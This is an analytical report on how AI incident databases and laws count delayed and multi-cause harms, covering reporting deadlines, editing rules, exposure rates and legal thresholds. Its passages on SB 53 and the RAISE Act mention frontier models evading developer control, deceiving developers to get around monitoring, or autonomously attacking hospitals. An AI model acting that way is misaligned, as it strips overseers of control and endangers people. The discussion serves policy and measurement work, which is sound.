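Suppose a man dies in January 2027 after long conversations with a chatbot. His family reads the logs in February 2028 and writes to the developer, which receives the letter on 1 March. If the developer has signed the Code and had no earlier reason to suspect its model, a report on 11 March 2028 is on time, even though it comes about fourteen months after the death. A regulator who dated harms by when they were reported would count this one in 2028 instead of 2027.

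In the case of the missed tumour, a ten-day limit could have shortened only the last two months, between the hospital's review and the public entry, and only if the authorities had published the report. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident may even discourage companies from looking for incidents. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents.

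The first report under the Code must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best available estimates, so regulators can date harms by when the injury occurred. Signatories must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They may combine several similar incidents in one report, so there could be far fewer reports than incidents.

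The Article 73 deadlines may not affect the figures for some time. A page from Latvia's central bank, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft and takes the later of the two views on when the reporting duty starts, which would be December 2027 at the earliest. Once the duty starts, reports will probably arrive faster, so analysts should not apply growth factors from earlier years to the first years under the new rules.

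Records may also disappear before anyone notices a slow harm. Signatories of the Code must keep the documents they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. This rule helps only once a company has started a file, so if nobody suspects a model until eight years after the relevant conversation, the company will not have been required under this rule to keep the log.

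## Recording late and shared harms in an incident database

If the family of the woman with the missed tumour sues the hospital in 2027, newspapers will cover her death again, a court will publish documents and a regulator may open an inquiry. An editor at an incident database then has to decide whether any of this is a new incident.

### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database stores sources and events separately. A report is one source, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, and they attach every report about that event to it. Counting reports would mostly measure press interest, because the number of reports per incident varies widely. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 4,743 reports for 962 incidents in March 2025, or about five each, with 58 for the most heavily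 covered.

An issue is a hazard that nobody has yet connected to a harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this category because reports that seemed important but described no incident were piling up in the review queue. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors knew of no one the system had misidentified, so they had no incident to record, but they did not want to lose the reports.

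McGregor and colleagues also introduced the variant, a new event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. If the checkpoint system misidentified hundreds of people, editors could not write a full entry for each. They proposed numbering variants under the first incident, so the third variant of incident 900 would be 900.3. In the earlier example of an AI tool that missed tumours in 12 patients, the first patient could be the incident and the other 11 its variants. A chart that counts incidents would then show one harm instead of 12.

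Atherton and McGregor let editors give a repeated event its own incident if merging would hide a different place, actor or institutional response. If the 12 patients had been at 12 hospitals, editors might have recorded 12 incidents. The same deaths can therefore add one or 12 incidents to the total, and only a field for the number of people harmed would make the two versions comparable.

### A campaign and one event within it

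The extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 hit at least 17 organisations. An editor can record the whole campaign as one incident because the same criminal used the same tools for the same purpose. Suppose one victim was a hospital whose patients later found their records for sale. Atherton and McGregor allow a second incident for the hospital if someone has documented it independently and its date, victim or consequences make it useful to find separately. The same article can support both entries. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to create an entry for every target or transaction just to increase the number of records.

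This helps people who search for harm to hospitals, but it leads to double counting when someone adds up victims. The campaign entry covers 17 organisations and the hospital entry covers one of them again, so the total comes to 18. Editors link the two as "related incidents", but they use the same link for events that merely share an actor or a lawsuit, so a program can't use it to identify double counting. A separate "part of" link would solve this.

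### Why a lawsuit joins the old entry

A lawsuit, fine, recall or apology is normally recorded under the existing incident. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, and the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident. Similarly, a ruling in 2027 would not harm the woman with the missed tumour a second time, so it would not be a new incident. Under this rule, Sewell Setzer's death is one incident, no matter how often his mother's lawsuit was in the news.

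Sometimes a legal document is the first public sign of a harm. A recall notice may reveal crashes that nobody had recorded, and a class action may reveal years of discriminatory decisions. Editors then add a new incident to the database, but they date it to when the harm happened if they can.

The rule works less well for a harm that gets worse. Suppose an editor had recorded the woman's late diagnosis in 2025. Her death in 2026 would be a later stage of the same event, so the editor would update the description but leave the count and date unchanged. A yearly chart would not show that a non-fatal incident had become fatal. The editor could add a dated note about the death, but Atherton and McGregor make such notes optional.

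### Deaths that appear only in a study

Suppose researchers compare hospitals and estimate that tumours missed at those using a certain kind of AI scan reader led to 30 excess deaths. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat an aggregate study as an issue rather than an incident if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. The 30 deaths would therefore add nothing to the incident count, although a single unjustified account suspension can add one.

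The issue category also fits badly. An issue is by definition a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", such as a software flaw that nobody has exploited. These patients have died, and the study detected their deaths as a group, even if nobody knows their names.

The rule leaves editors a little discretion. If the study traced the harm to one faulty update at named hospitals between known dates, an editor could reasonably record the update as an incident and attach the study to it. The count would then rise by one rather than by 30.

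There are good reasons for the rule. An incident needs an event, a date and a harmed party, and a statistical study can't identify these for any single death. If the hospitals later identified eight patients whom the tool had harmed, an editor who had already entered 30 deaths wouldn't know how many to remove. Estimates also change without any new harm. The estimate of ransomware deaths changed when the researchers changed their comparison. Someone would have to decide which version to record, and editors with a background in news and AI are poorly placed to do so. One weak study could also add more deaths to the database than a year of careful entries.

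The case against the rule is that it leaves out some kinds of harm much more than others. A robotaxi crash has a victim and a date, so it enters the count. Late deaths with several causes are the most likely to show up only in statistics, so the database will make diagnostic tools look safer than self-driving cars even if the tools kill more people. The gap between counted and estimated deaths can be as large as it was for Hurricane Maria, whose two death tolls were 64 and 2,975. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the database is not a census and that harm within ordinary administration may be underrepresented, but people who share a chart of the data rarely include the warning.

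The objections to counting statistical deaths are objections to mixing them with incidents, so the deaths should still have a proper record. A fifth record type, the estimate, would provide one, with fields for the population, the period, the comparison and the range. Editors could link an estimate to any incident it covers but would not add it to the incident count.

Editing practice may also have changed. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the database chose to index harms to society as a whole, citing the entry on YouTube's election-fraud recommendations as an example. An editor who followed the 2026 guide strictly might file that source as an issue. If editors have become stricter, a chart that spans both periods could show a fall in diffuse harm that never happened.

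### Entries are not victims

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm represented 10,014 to 110,025 conversations in 2025. They had a language model read each entry's title, description and list of parties, and give the lowest and highest number of harmful conversations the entry might cover. A program then added up the low numbers and the high numbers separately.

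Three of the 12 entries were composites that each described a broad pattern. One reported a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI. The other two account for nearly the whole total. One of these was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. The total's digits suggest that the language model guessed round numbers of about 10,000 and 110,000 for these two, and that the other entries added only a handful.

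The range is therefore not a statistical margin of error. It also mixes different things, because OpenAI's statement was about users in distress, many of whom will have received a good reply. Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar search on the OECD's monitor. They also used OpenAI's published figures and the number of people who use chatbots to make a separate estimate for American users.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
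|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations those entries represent | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| People harmed in those OECD entries, without composites and duplicates | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Harmful conversations estimated from usage figures | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

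In one database, 12 entries covered at least 10,000 conversations. In the other, 77 entries turned out to concern four people. The number of entries therefore understates the number of people in the first database and overstates it in the second.

The last row is probably the best guide to the scale of the problem, though it assumes that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT and get similar replies. It does not count victims, because a bad reply may harm nobody and one person may have dozens of such conversations. Only one row counts people, and its figure depends on which cases reached the news.

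The same problem affects other kinds of harm. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that investigators and journalists sometimes group crashes without giving enough detail to tell them apart, so editors can't record them separately.

### What editors learned from 750 incidents

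Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents to find which were hardest to record. Late and shared harms often combine several of the problems they describe: unclear dates, repeated events, harm spread thinly over many people, and uncertain causes.

The editors offer no general remedy for unclear dates. For long disinformation campaigns, they recorded the campaign as a whole. They gave an event within it, such as a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, a separate entry when there was enough reporting. The 2026 guide made that practice a rule.

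For repeated events, they recommend variants and specialised databases, such as one that covers only political deepfakes. A specialised database would suit medicine well. Radiologists who ran a register of AI errors could require the original scan, the tool's log and the stage of the cancer at diagnosis. A general database can't expect these from people who send in news articles.

Incident databases handle thinly spread harm least well. A classification scheme developed at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, separates tangible harm, which someone can observe as an injury or loss, from intangible harm, such as an offence against social norms. If an AI tool slightly raises the death rate among patients, the extra deaths don't fit well in either group, because death is tangible but nobody can observe which patients the tool killed.

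Their most useful remedy is for uncertain causes. Some facts are unavailable to an editor, and others are lost for good, for example because someone destroyed the logs. A second scheme, which classifies technical failures, therefore requires the person coding an incident to mark each cause as known or potential, save the passage that supports it and explain the choice. Another expert can later upgrade or downgrade the label. This is close to a causal grade, but it covers why the AI failed, not whether the failure caused the harm. A coder could be certain that poor training data made the tool miss the tumour and still not know whether the miss led to the woman's death.

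Applying these schemes takes a lot of work. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, coders had applied the CSET scheme to 214 incidents and the other scheme to 188, so each covered at most slightly more than a quarter of the database.

### How other collections code the same harm

Mengesha and colleagues found that the OECD's monitor, which relies on software, contains many more duplicates and composite stories than the AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission. When they compared the two, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and the database 1,460. Both draw on much the same news coverage, so the gap is a poor measure of how much harm each covers.

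MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports and rates the severity of each category of harm separately. It can help users find the worst cases, but it relies on the database's decisions about what to include and how to group events. If editors filed a study of 30 deaths as an issue rather than an incident, the tracker can't add those deaths back to the incident count.

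Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared two of the main public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, as of September 2024. Neither had a field for an incident's severity or cause. Their proposed standard has 30 fields, including severity, cause and software version. Recording the version would connect the woman's death to the release in use in March 2023. But the standard has only one incident date, and no field for the number of people harmed or the strength of the causal evidence.

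The most detailed coding rules are in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI systems cause. The study combined records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents, and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Half of the 1,901 involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed.

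The codebook treats later lawsuits as part of the original incident, as the AI Incident Database does. In practice, the software first looks for matches among records dated within 45 days of each other. Records further apart can be merged if they share an article or a database number, but a lawsuit that surfaces two years after a death could still be counted as a new incident. When in doubt, the coders keep records separate because they would rather leave a duplicate than lose an incident by merging it with another.

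Allmendinger and colleagues also record when the harm began, separately from the date in the original database. Where they knew both dates, the database's date was typically 117 days later, and at least 485 days later for a quarter of these incidents. They could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents.

The codebook is weaker on shared causes. It allows several types of harm per incident but only one "impact layer", which is the place where the harm first arose. The layers are the AI system's own behaviour, people's interaction with it, and the wider systems around it. The woman's case involves all three, because the tool made a mistake, the radiologist relied on it and the hospital had too few staff. A coder would have to choose the AI system's behaviour, because the tool's mistake came first. A separate field for whether a person approved the AI's output would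 still cover the radiologist, but the understaffing would go unrecorded. A table of incidents by layer would therefore understate how often organisations contribute to harm.

### Whether coders agree

Detailed fields are useful only if two people who read the same file fill them in the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Allmendinger and colleagues used one language model to code every incident and compared its labels with a person's on 100 of them. Kappa was 0.92 across all the labels. A second language model independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The table shows how well the two models agreed over three runs.

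| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Organisation that provided the AI system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who was harmed | 0.76–0.83 |
| Impact layer | 0.73–0.80 |
| Organisation that used the AI system | 0.66–0.84 |

These are good results, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a human coder is more reassuring. The impact layer is one of the less consistent labels, perhaps because many incidents involve more than one layer.

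Mengesha and colleagues compared their language model with three or four people on two questions, one about chatbots and one about injuries and damage involving self-driving cars. On whether an entry fully matched the chatbot question, the average kappa was 0.81 between the model and a person and 0.68 between two people. For the self-driving-car question, the figures were 0.69 and 0.56. On whether a self-driving-car entry described the right kind of harm, the model agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other (0.51 against 0.80). The researchers describe the exercise as a sanity check because it had so few raters.

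They do not report how well coders agreed on the number of harms in each entry, although that judgement produced the range of 10,014 to 110,025. MIT says its tracker agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but publishes no figure with the claim. None of these tests measured agreement on how strongly the evidence shows that the AI helped cause the harm, which is probably the hardest judgement. Coders can also agree on a wrong answer, especially if they all rely on the same newspaper article.

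### The fields that a late harm needs

The AI Incident Database's main fields cover the event, its date, the organisations involved, the harmed parties and the AI system. A late or shared harm needs seven more:

- **Causal grade.** The editor grades each harm separately, so that a probable late diagnosis doesn't turn into a probable death.
- **Other causes.** These include people, organisations and illnesses, with a note on whether each one contributed alongside the AI or might explain the harm without it.
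- **Number harmed, as a range.** The entry must give the unit, such as patients, families or conversations. Identified victims and statistical estimates go on separate lines, which nobody should add together.
- **Type of evidence.** An allegation, a company's admission, a settlement, an official finding and a statistical study support very different conclusions.
- **Date of the AI system's action.** For a system in continuous use, this is a period.
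- **Date of harm.** If the harm developed in stages, each stage needs its own date.
- **Revision history.** Each change needs a date, the old value, the new value and the reason.

The last field matters even when nobody revises an individual case. Atherton and McGregor point out that merging two records for the same company can change its incident total without any new incident. An analyst who doesn't know the records were merged could mistake the change for a sudden rise in incidents.

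Editors don't have time to fill in seven more fields for every entry. It would be more realistic to require the fields only when someone died, when the harm appeared more than a year after the AI system's action, or when the sources name another serious cause. "Not known" must be an acceptable answer, since editors who have to enter a number will guess.

### One entry filled in

The AI Incident Database lists the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as Incident 101, "Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm". Paeth and colleagues cite it with the year 2018, five years after the tax authority began using the model and a year after the ombudsman's report. The table shows how an editor could fill in the additional fields from the facts given earlier.

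| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Causal grade | Probable that the model contributed to wrongful demands on some families, because officials checked applicants with high scores. Possible, at most, for a particular family until someone finds its score. Possible for children taken into care |
| Other causes | Officials who demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes; a fraud team that investigated all parents at certain childminding agencies |
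| Number harmed | By the whole affair: more than 40,000 parents recognised by 2025. By the model: not estimated, and probably far fewer. Children taken into care: 1,675 in affected families, with no estimate of how many placements the affair caused |
| Type of evidence | A parliamentary inquiry and individual compensation decisions for the affair. For children in care, a statistical comparison that found no evidence of a higher risk |
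| Date of action | From 2013. Nationality was an input until 2018 |
| Date of harm | From 2005 for the affair, and no earlier than 2013 for the model's part. No clear end date |
| Revision history | August 2017: 232 families. January 2021: about 26,000 parents. 2025: more than 40,000, partly because compensation encouraged more parents to apply. Children in care: raised from 1,115 to 1,675 in 2022 after a wider count |

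The completed fields don't support the entry's title, which blames the algorithm alone for the false accusations. A more accurate title would say that a tax authority using a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud. The field for the number of people harmed by the model remains blank because nobody has matched the recognised parents with their risk scores. If the tax authority still has those scores, researchers could start by counting how many of the parents the model had flagged before officials investigated them.

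## Using the counts in risk assessment and legal thresholds

Even if researchers matched the Dutch parents with their risk scores and learned how many families the model had harmed, they would still need to know the exposure, which here is the number of families scored. A model that wrongly flags 5,000 families out of 10,000 is far more dangerous than one that wrongly flags 5,000 out of a million.

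### Choosing what to divide by

Driverless cars are the easiest case, because people already measure driving in miles. Mengesha and colleagues used the crash reports that companies must file with the American road safety regulator. These covered 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage rather than injuries. The distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5, although the crash count alone would suggest that the cars had become more dangerous.

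Nobody publishes the industry's total mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the figure of 187 million miles from the mileage that Waymo, the largest operator, announces for its own cars. They used the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using each share separately gives about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles for 2025. Both are below 9.4, so the improvement is probably real, but it could be anything from a fifth to a half. The rates also can't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers without a crash rate for people on the same roads, counted by the same rules.

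For a chatbot, an analyst could count users, all conversations, or only the conversations in which the harm could happen. Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number of harmful replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of these conversations that had a harmful reply fell from 60% to 33%.

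The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests, not from anything that happened to users, because the researchers calculated the harmful replies by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate derived from those tests. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so both percentages are probably too high for ordinary ones. Conversations may also be the wrong unit for a suicide that follows ten months of daily use. If the danger builds up over time, one person having a thousand conversations is not equivalent to a thousand people having one each, and months of heavy use per person would be a better measure of exposure.

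Dividing a diagnostic tool's missed tumours by the number of scans it reads, the obvious choice, gives a rate that depends heavily on who the patients are. Suppose a tool misses one tumour in ten. One hospital uses it on 10,000 patients with symptoms, of whom 500 have a tumour, and it misses 50. Another uses it to screen 10,000 healthy people, of whom 50 have a tumour, and it misses five. The tool looks ten times as dangerous per scan in the first hospital, even though it misses the same share of tumours in both. An engineer should therefore divide by the number of tumours, while a hospital manager who wants to know how many patients to expect back with a late diagnosis should divide by the number of scans.

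Sometimes nobody records how much people use a system. Abraham and colleagues had no usage figures for deepfakes, so they used the number of "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake programs on the website GitHub, halving each star's value every two years. Programmers give stars to programs they like or want to bookmark, so stars are a very weak measure of how many fake videos people made with them.

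### A framework for trends

Mengesha and colleagues built their estimates into a general procedure, which starts with the standard question described earlier, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Here S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count and T is the timeframe. For the missed tumour, the question could be "Among patients with lung cancer whose scans an AI tool read, how many had a tumour on a scan that the tool marked as clear, per year of scan?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm.

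The analyst then estimates both quantities for two periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Industry mileage scaled up from Waymo's |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A panel's estimate of how often criminals clone voices |
| 4 | Abstain | No estimate |

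An analyst should abstain if the experts can't agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. The final result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate that went into it. The researchers' software also reports no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches in the database. Their search for chatbot entries found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025, so the software would not report this rise as a trend.

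If the analyst has usable estimates, the direction of exposure and the direction of harm per exposure together give one of four classes.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently, perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
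| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue as before |

The researchers class both driverless cars and chatbots as mitigating, with probabilities of 91% and 59% after allowing for uncertainty. They set the size of that uncertainty by rough judgement, so the percentages are less exact than they look. The label can also mislead, because the number of driverless-car crashes nearly doubled in a year. A regulator deciding whether each car is safe enough needs the crash rate, but a hospital planning its emergency department needs the number of crashes.

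The option to abstain is probably the most useful part of the framework, because it stops analysts from presenting a guess as a trend. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. In Verizon's annual reports, recorded breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between two successive years, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. No source showed which attacks had used AI. There was also no good measure of exposure, because attackers don't announce their attempts and firms rarely report the ones that fail, so the researchers labelled the question unclassifiable.

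### News counts against official crash reports

Many people who use incident databases have only counts based on news reports. Abraham and colleagues tested how accurate such counts are for driverless cars, the one field with good official data. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report any collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

The researchers defined six phases in the life of an AI harm, from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to a stage at which incidents are rare and under control. They assigned every month to a phase twice, once using incidents from the AI Incident Database and once using California's collision reports. The two results agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, or 13 months. (The dates given in the paper, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months.)

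Given how often each phase came up in each set of data, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7% of months. Cohen's kappa, used earlier to compare coders, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the two classifications achieved:

kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

That is hardly better than chance.

Part of this disagreement was inevitable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in the "no known incidents" phase, but California had at least one collision every month and was never in that phase. Without those 46 months, the two classifications agree in 13 of the remaining 39, and kappa rises to about 0.15, which is still poor, assuming California's phases were as varied in those 39 months as in the whole period. The two sources also cover different cars and incidents. The database includes Teslas with a human supervising and some incidents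 outside California, while the state's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover.

Late reporting doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months did not make it statistically significant.

A monthly rise in incidents in a news-based database is therefore very weak evidence that a technology became more dangerous that month. The database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, so one more crash that journalists cover can change the phase. Yearly totals for more common kinds of incident may be more reliable, but this study did not test them. News counts will probably be less reliable for slow harms, which the press covers less.

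Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same records by reading them. From the database alone, they identified Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after it dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. These findings reflect changes in the number of driverless cars on the road, which is useful to know, but not in how dangerous each car was. The test was also not blind, because the same team had already analysed the state's data.

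### When the harm has not appeared yet

Official data would not be enough to forecast a harm that takes years to appear. Suppose one in every 10,000 scans that an AI tool reads leads to a death three years later, and use of the tool doubles every year, from 100,000 scans in 2023 to 800,000 in 2026. The 10 deaths in 2026 result from the 2023 scans. An analyst who divides those deaths by the number of scans in 2026 gets 1.25 deaths per 100,000 scans, when the true rate is 10 per 100,000.

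If use then stays at 800,000 scans a year, deaths will rise to 20 in 2027, 40 in 2028 and 80 in 2029. Mengesha and colleagues' grid would class the tool as escalating, because exposure is flat and harm per exposure seems to double every year, but the tool is as dangerous as it was in 2023. Dividing each year's deaths by the number of scans done in the year when the AI system contributed to them would correct this, but that is possible only if the records include the date of the system's action.

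A record with no deaths is even easier to misread. Statisticians often apply the rule of three to such records. If *n* independent uses have caused no deaths, the risk per use is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. If the risk per use is *p*, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance is 5% when *np* is about 3, so any higher risk would have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time. A million uses without a death therefore give an upper bound of 3 deaths per million.

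Suppose that only a fifth of the deaths would have appeared by now. A million uses then provide as much evidence as 200,000 uses whose full consequences are known, so the upper bound is 3 ÷ 200,000, or 15 per million.

A share as low as a fifth is quite realistic for a tool that has become popular recently, as this invented example shows:

| Year of use | Uses | Share of deaths that would have appeared by the end of 2026 | Effective uses |
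|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 |
| 2024 | 150,000 | 40% | 60,000 |
| 2025 | 250,000 | 16% | 40,000 |
| 2026 | 500,000 | 4% | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200,000 |

Half the uses took place in the last year but contribute only a tenth of the evidence. If hospitals plan 10 million uses for 2027, the uncorrected bound allows for up to 30 eventual deaths and the corrected bound for up to 150. Both are upper limits rather than predictions, and the true number could be zero. If one death were reported tomorrow, the corrected bound would rise to about 24 deaths per million uses.

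The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The uses are independent and about equally risky.** A faulty update that harms thousands of patients at once breaks this assumption, and so does a group of patients who are much more vulnerable than the rest.
- **Someone recognises and records every death that has appeared.** If investigators trace only one death in ten to the tool, the bound is 150 per million instead of 15. For late harms with several causes, this is the assumption most likely to fail.
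- **The timing is known.** A tool with no recorded deaths can't supply its own timing, so the analyst has to borrow it, for example from studies of how fast untreated tumours kill or from the factors used to correct for late reports. If the share that has appeared is a tenth and not a fifth, the bound doubles to 30 per million.
- **Future use resembles past use.** A new version of the tool, or a new kind of patient, needs its own evidence.

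### More than 50 people or $1 billion

Some laws apply only to harms above a certain size, so the counting method can decide whether a law applies. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier" AI models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model, or the model's use, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must arise "from a single incident".

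The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report harm from such a risk to the state within 15 days of discovering it. They must also report some much smaller events, including a single death or injury that results from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control. They may also have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if it hurts nobody.

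The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and specifies that a fall in share value is not property damage. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has happened. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

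Suppose a frontier model, acting without human oversight, attacks the computers of a hospital group. Eight patients die within a month, and another 52 die over the next two years because the attack delayed their cancer diagnoses. Neither state's definition has a time limit, so all 60 deaths can count as arising from the single incident, and the total eventually passes 50. Proving this is harder. Investigators might identify only a dozen of the deaths individually and detect the rest only as excess deaths, and neither law specifies whether a statistical estimate is enough. The developer also has to report the incident without access to the hospital group's records.

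Now suppose the model attacks ten unconnected hospitals over three years, and six patients die in each attack. The total is again 60, but no single attack comes close to the threshold, and the deaths would be counted together only if a regulator treated the whole campaign as one incident. Neither law defines where an incident begins and ends. The definition therefore works badly for many small events that add up, though it handles one event with late effects reasonably well.

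A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over several years would probably fall outside the definition for two reasons. Each death would look like a separate incident, and encouraging suicide in conversation is not one of the model behaviors the definition lists.

Shared causes are less of a problem. A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause, and neither law divides a harm among its causes. If a model was one of three causes of 60 deaths, fractional counting in equal shares would give 20, which is below the threshold. The wording supports full counting, which gives 60. But neither law defines "materially", so a developer could still argue that its model's part was too small. New York's act allows a large developer to assert that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. That clause is in the section on penalties and does not change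 the definition of a reportable incident, so it shouldn't excuse a developer from reporting.

The $6.3 billion Binance theft shows how much the list of conduct matters. It was a single theft of more than six times the property threshold, and AI was a contributing cause. But people planned it and hijacked the company's AI tool, so it falls outside the definition, whatever its size, unless that tool was a frontier model that either carried out the theft without meaningful human oversight or escaped its user's control.

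California may tighten its rules. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and his office announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 already requires yearly recommendations on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the review does not have to cover the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

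California and New York exempt the reports from public-records laws, so the reports will be of limited use to people who keep public databases. California will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but database editors who see only a total can't tell which of the incidents they have already recorded.

### The OECD's "AI disaster"

The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* proposes a category for the worst cases, "AI disaster", with no numerical threshold. It defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The effects can be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting.

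This definition explicitly allows for harm that lasts for years. It also covers harm with several causes, because it builds on the OECD's definition of an incident, for which an indirect contribution is enough. But it requires disruption, which excludes many slow harms. If an AI tool's errors led to 600 additional cancer deaths across a large country over ten years, that would be about one a week. Hospitals would still have enough beds, and society would keep functioning, largely because nobody would notice the extra deaths. A cyberattack that closed the only hospital on an island for a month might qualify with far fewer deaths.

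Because there is no number, two governments could also disagree about the same event. That is tolerable in a term for discussing policy, but a company with 72 hours to decide whether to file a report needs something more definite.

### Grouping incidents that share a cause

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Their version deals directly with small harms that add up. An assessor works through eight questions:

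1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing rule exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes straight to an international response, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
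5. What kind of harm has happened, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers determine whether there is an international response, an alert to other countries or no action. The fourth question would solve the problem of the ten hospitals, because the assessor would combine the six deaths in each attack into 60 deaths with one root cause and judge the severity of the total. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which require companies to combine related failures. Gomez and colleagues also criticise SB 53 for having no such provision.

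Of ten incidents tested against the criteria, five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. One that qualified was the mass production of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, which at the peak generated about 6,700 an hour without the consent of the people shown. Any one image might rate as a moderate harm, but together they were severe.

But the result for the Grok images depended heavily on judgement. The criteria require a severity of at least four on a five-point scale for a response by this route. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that neither the Grok images nor psychological harm from chatbots reached four in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both cases reached three in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores. A different assessor could have rated both cases three and sent them to a lower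 level.

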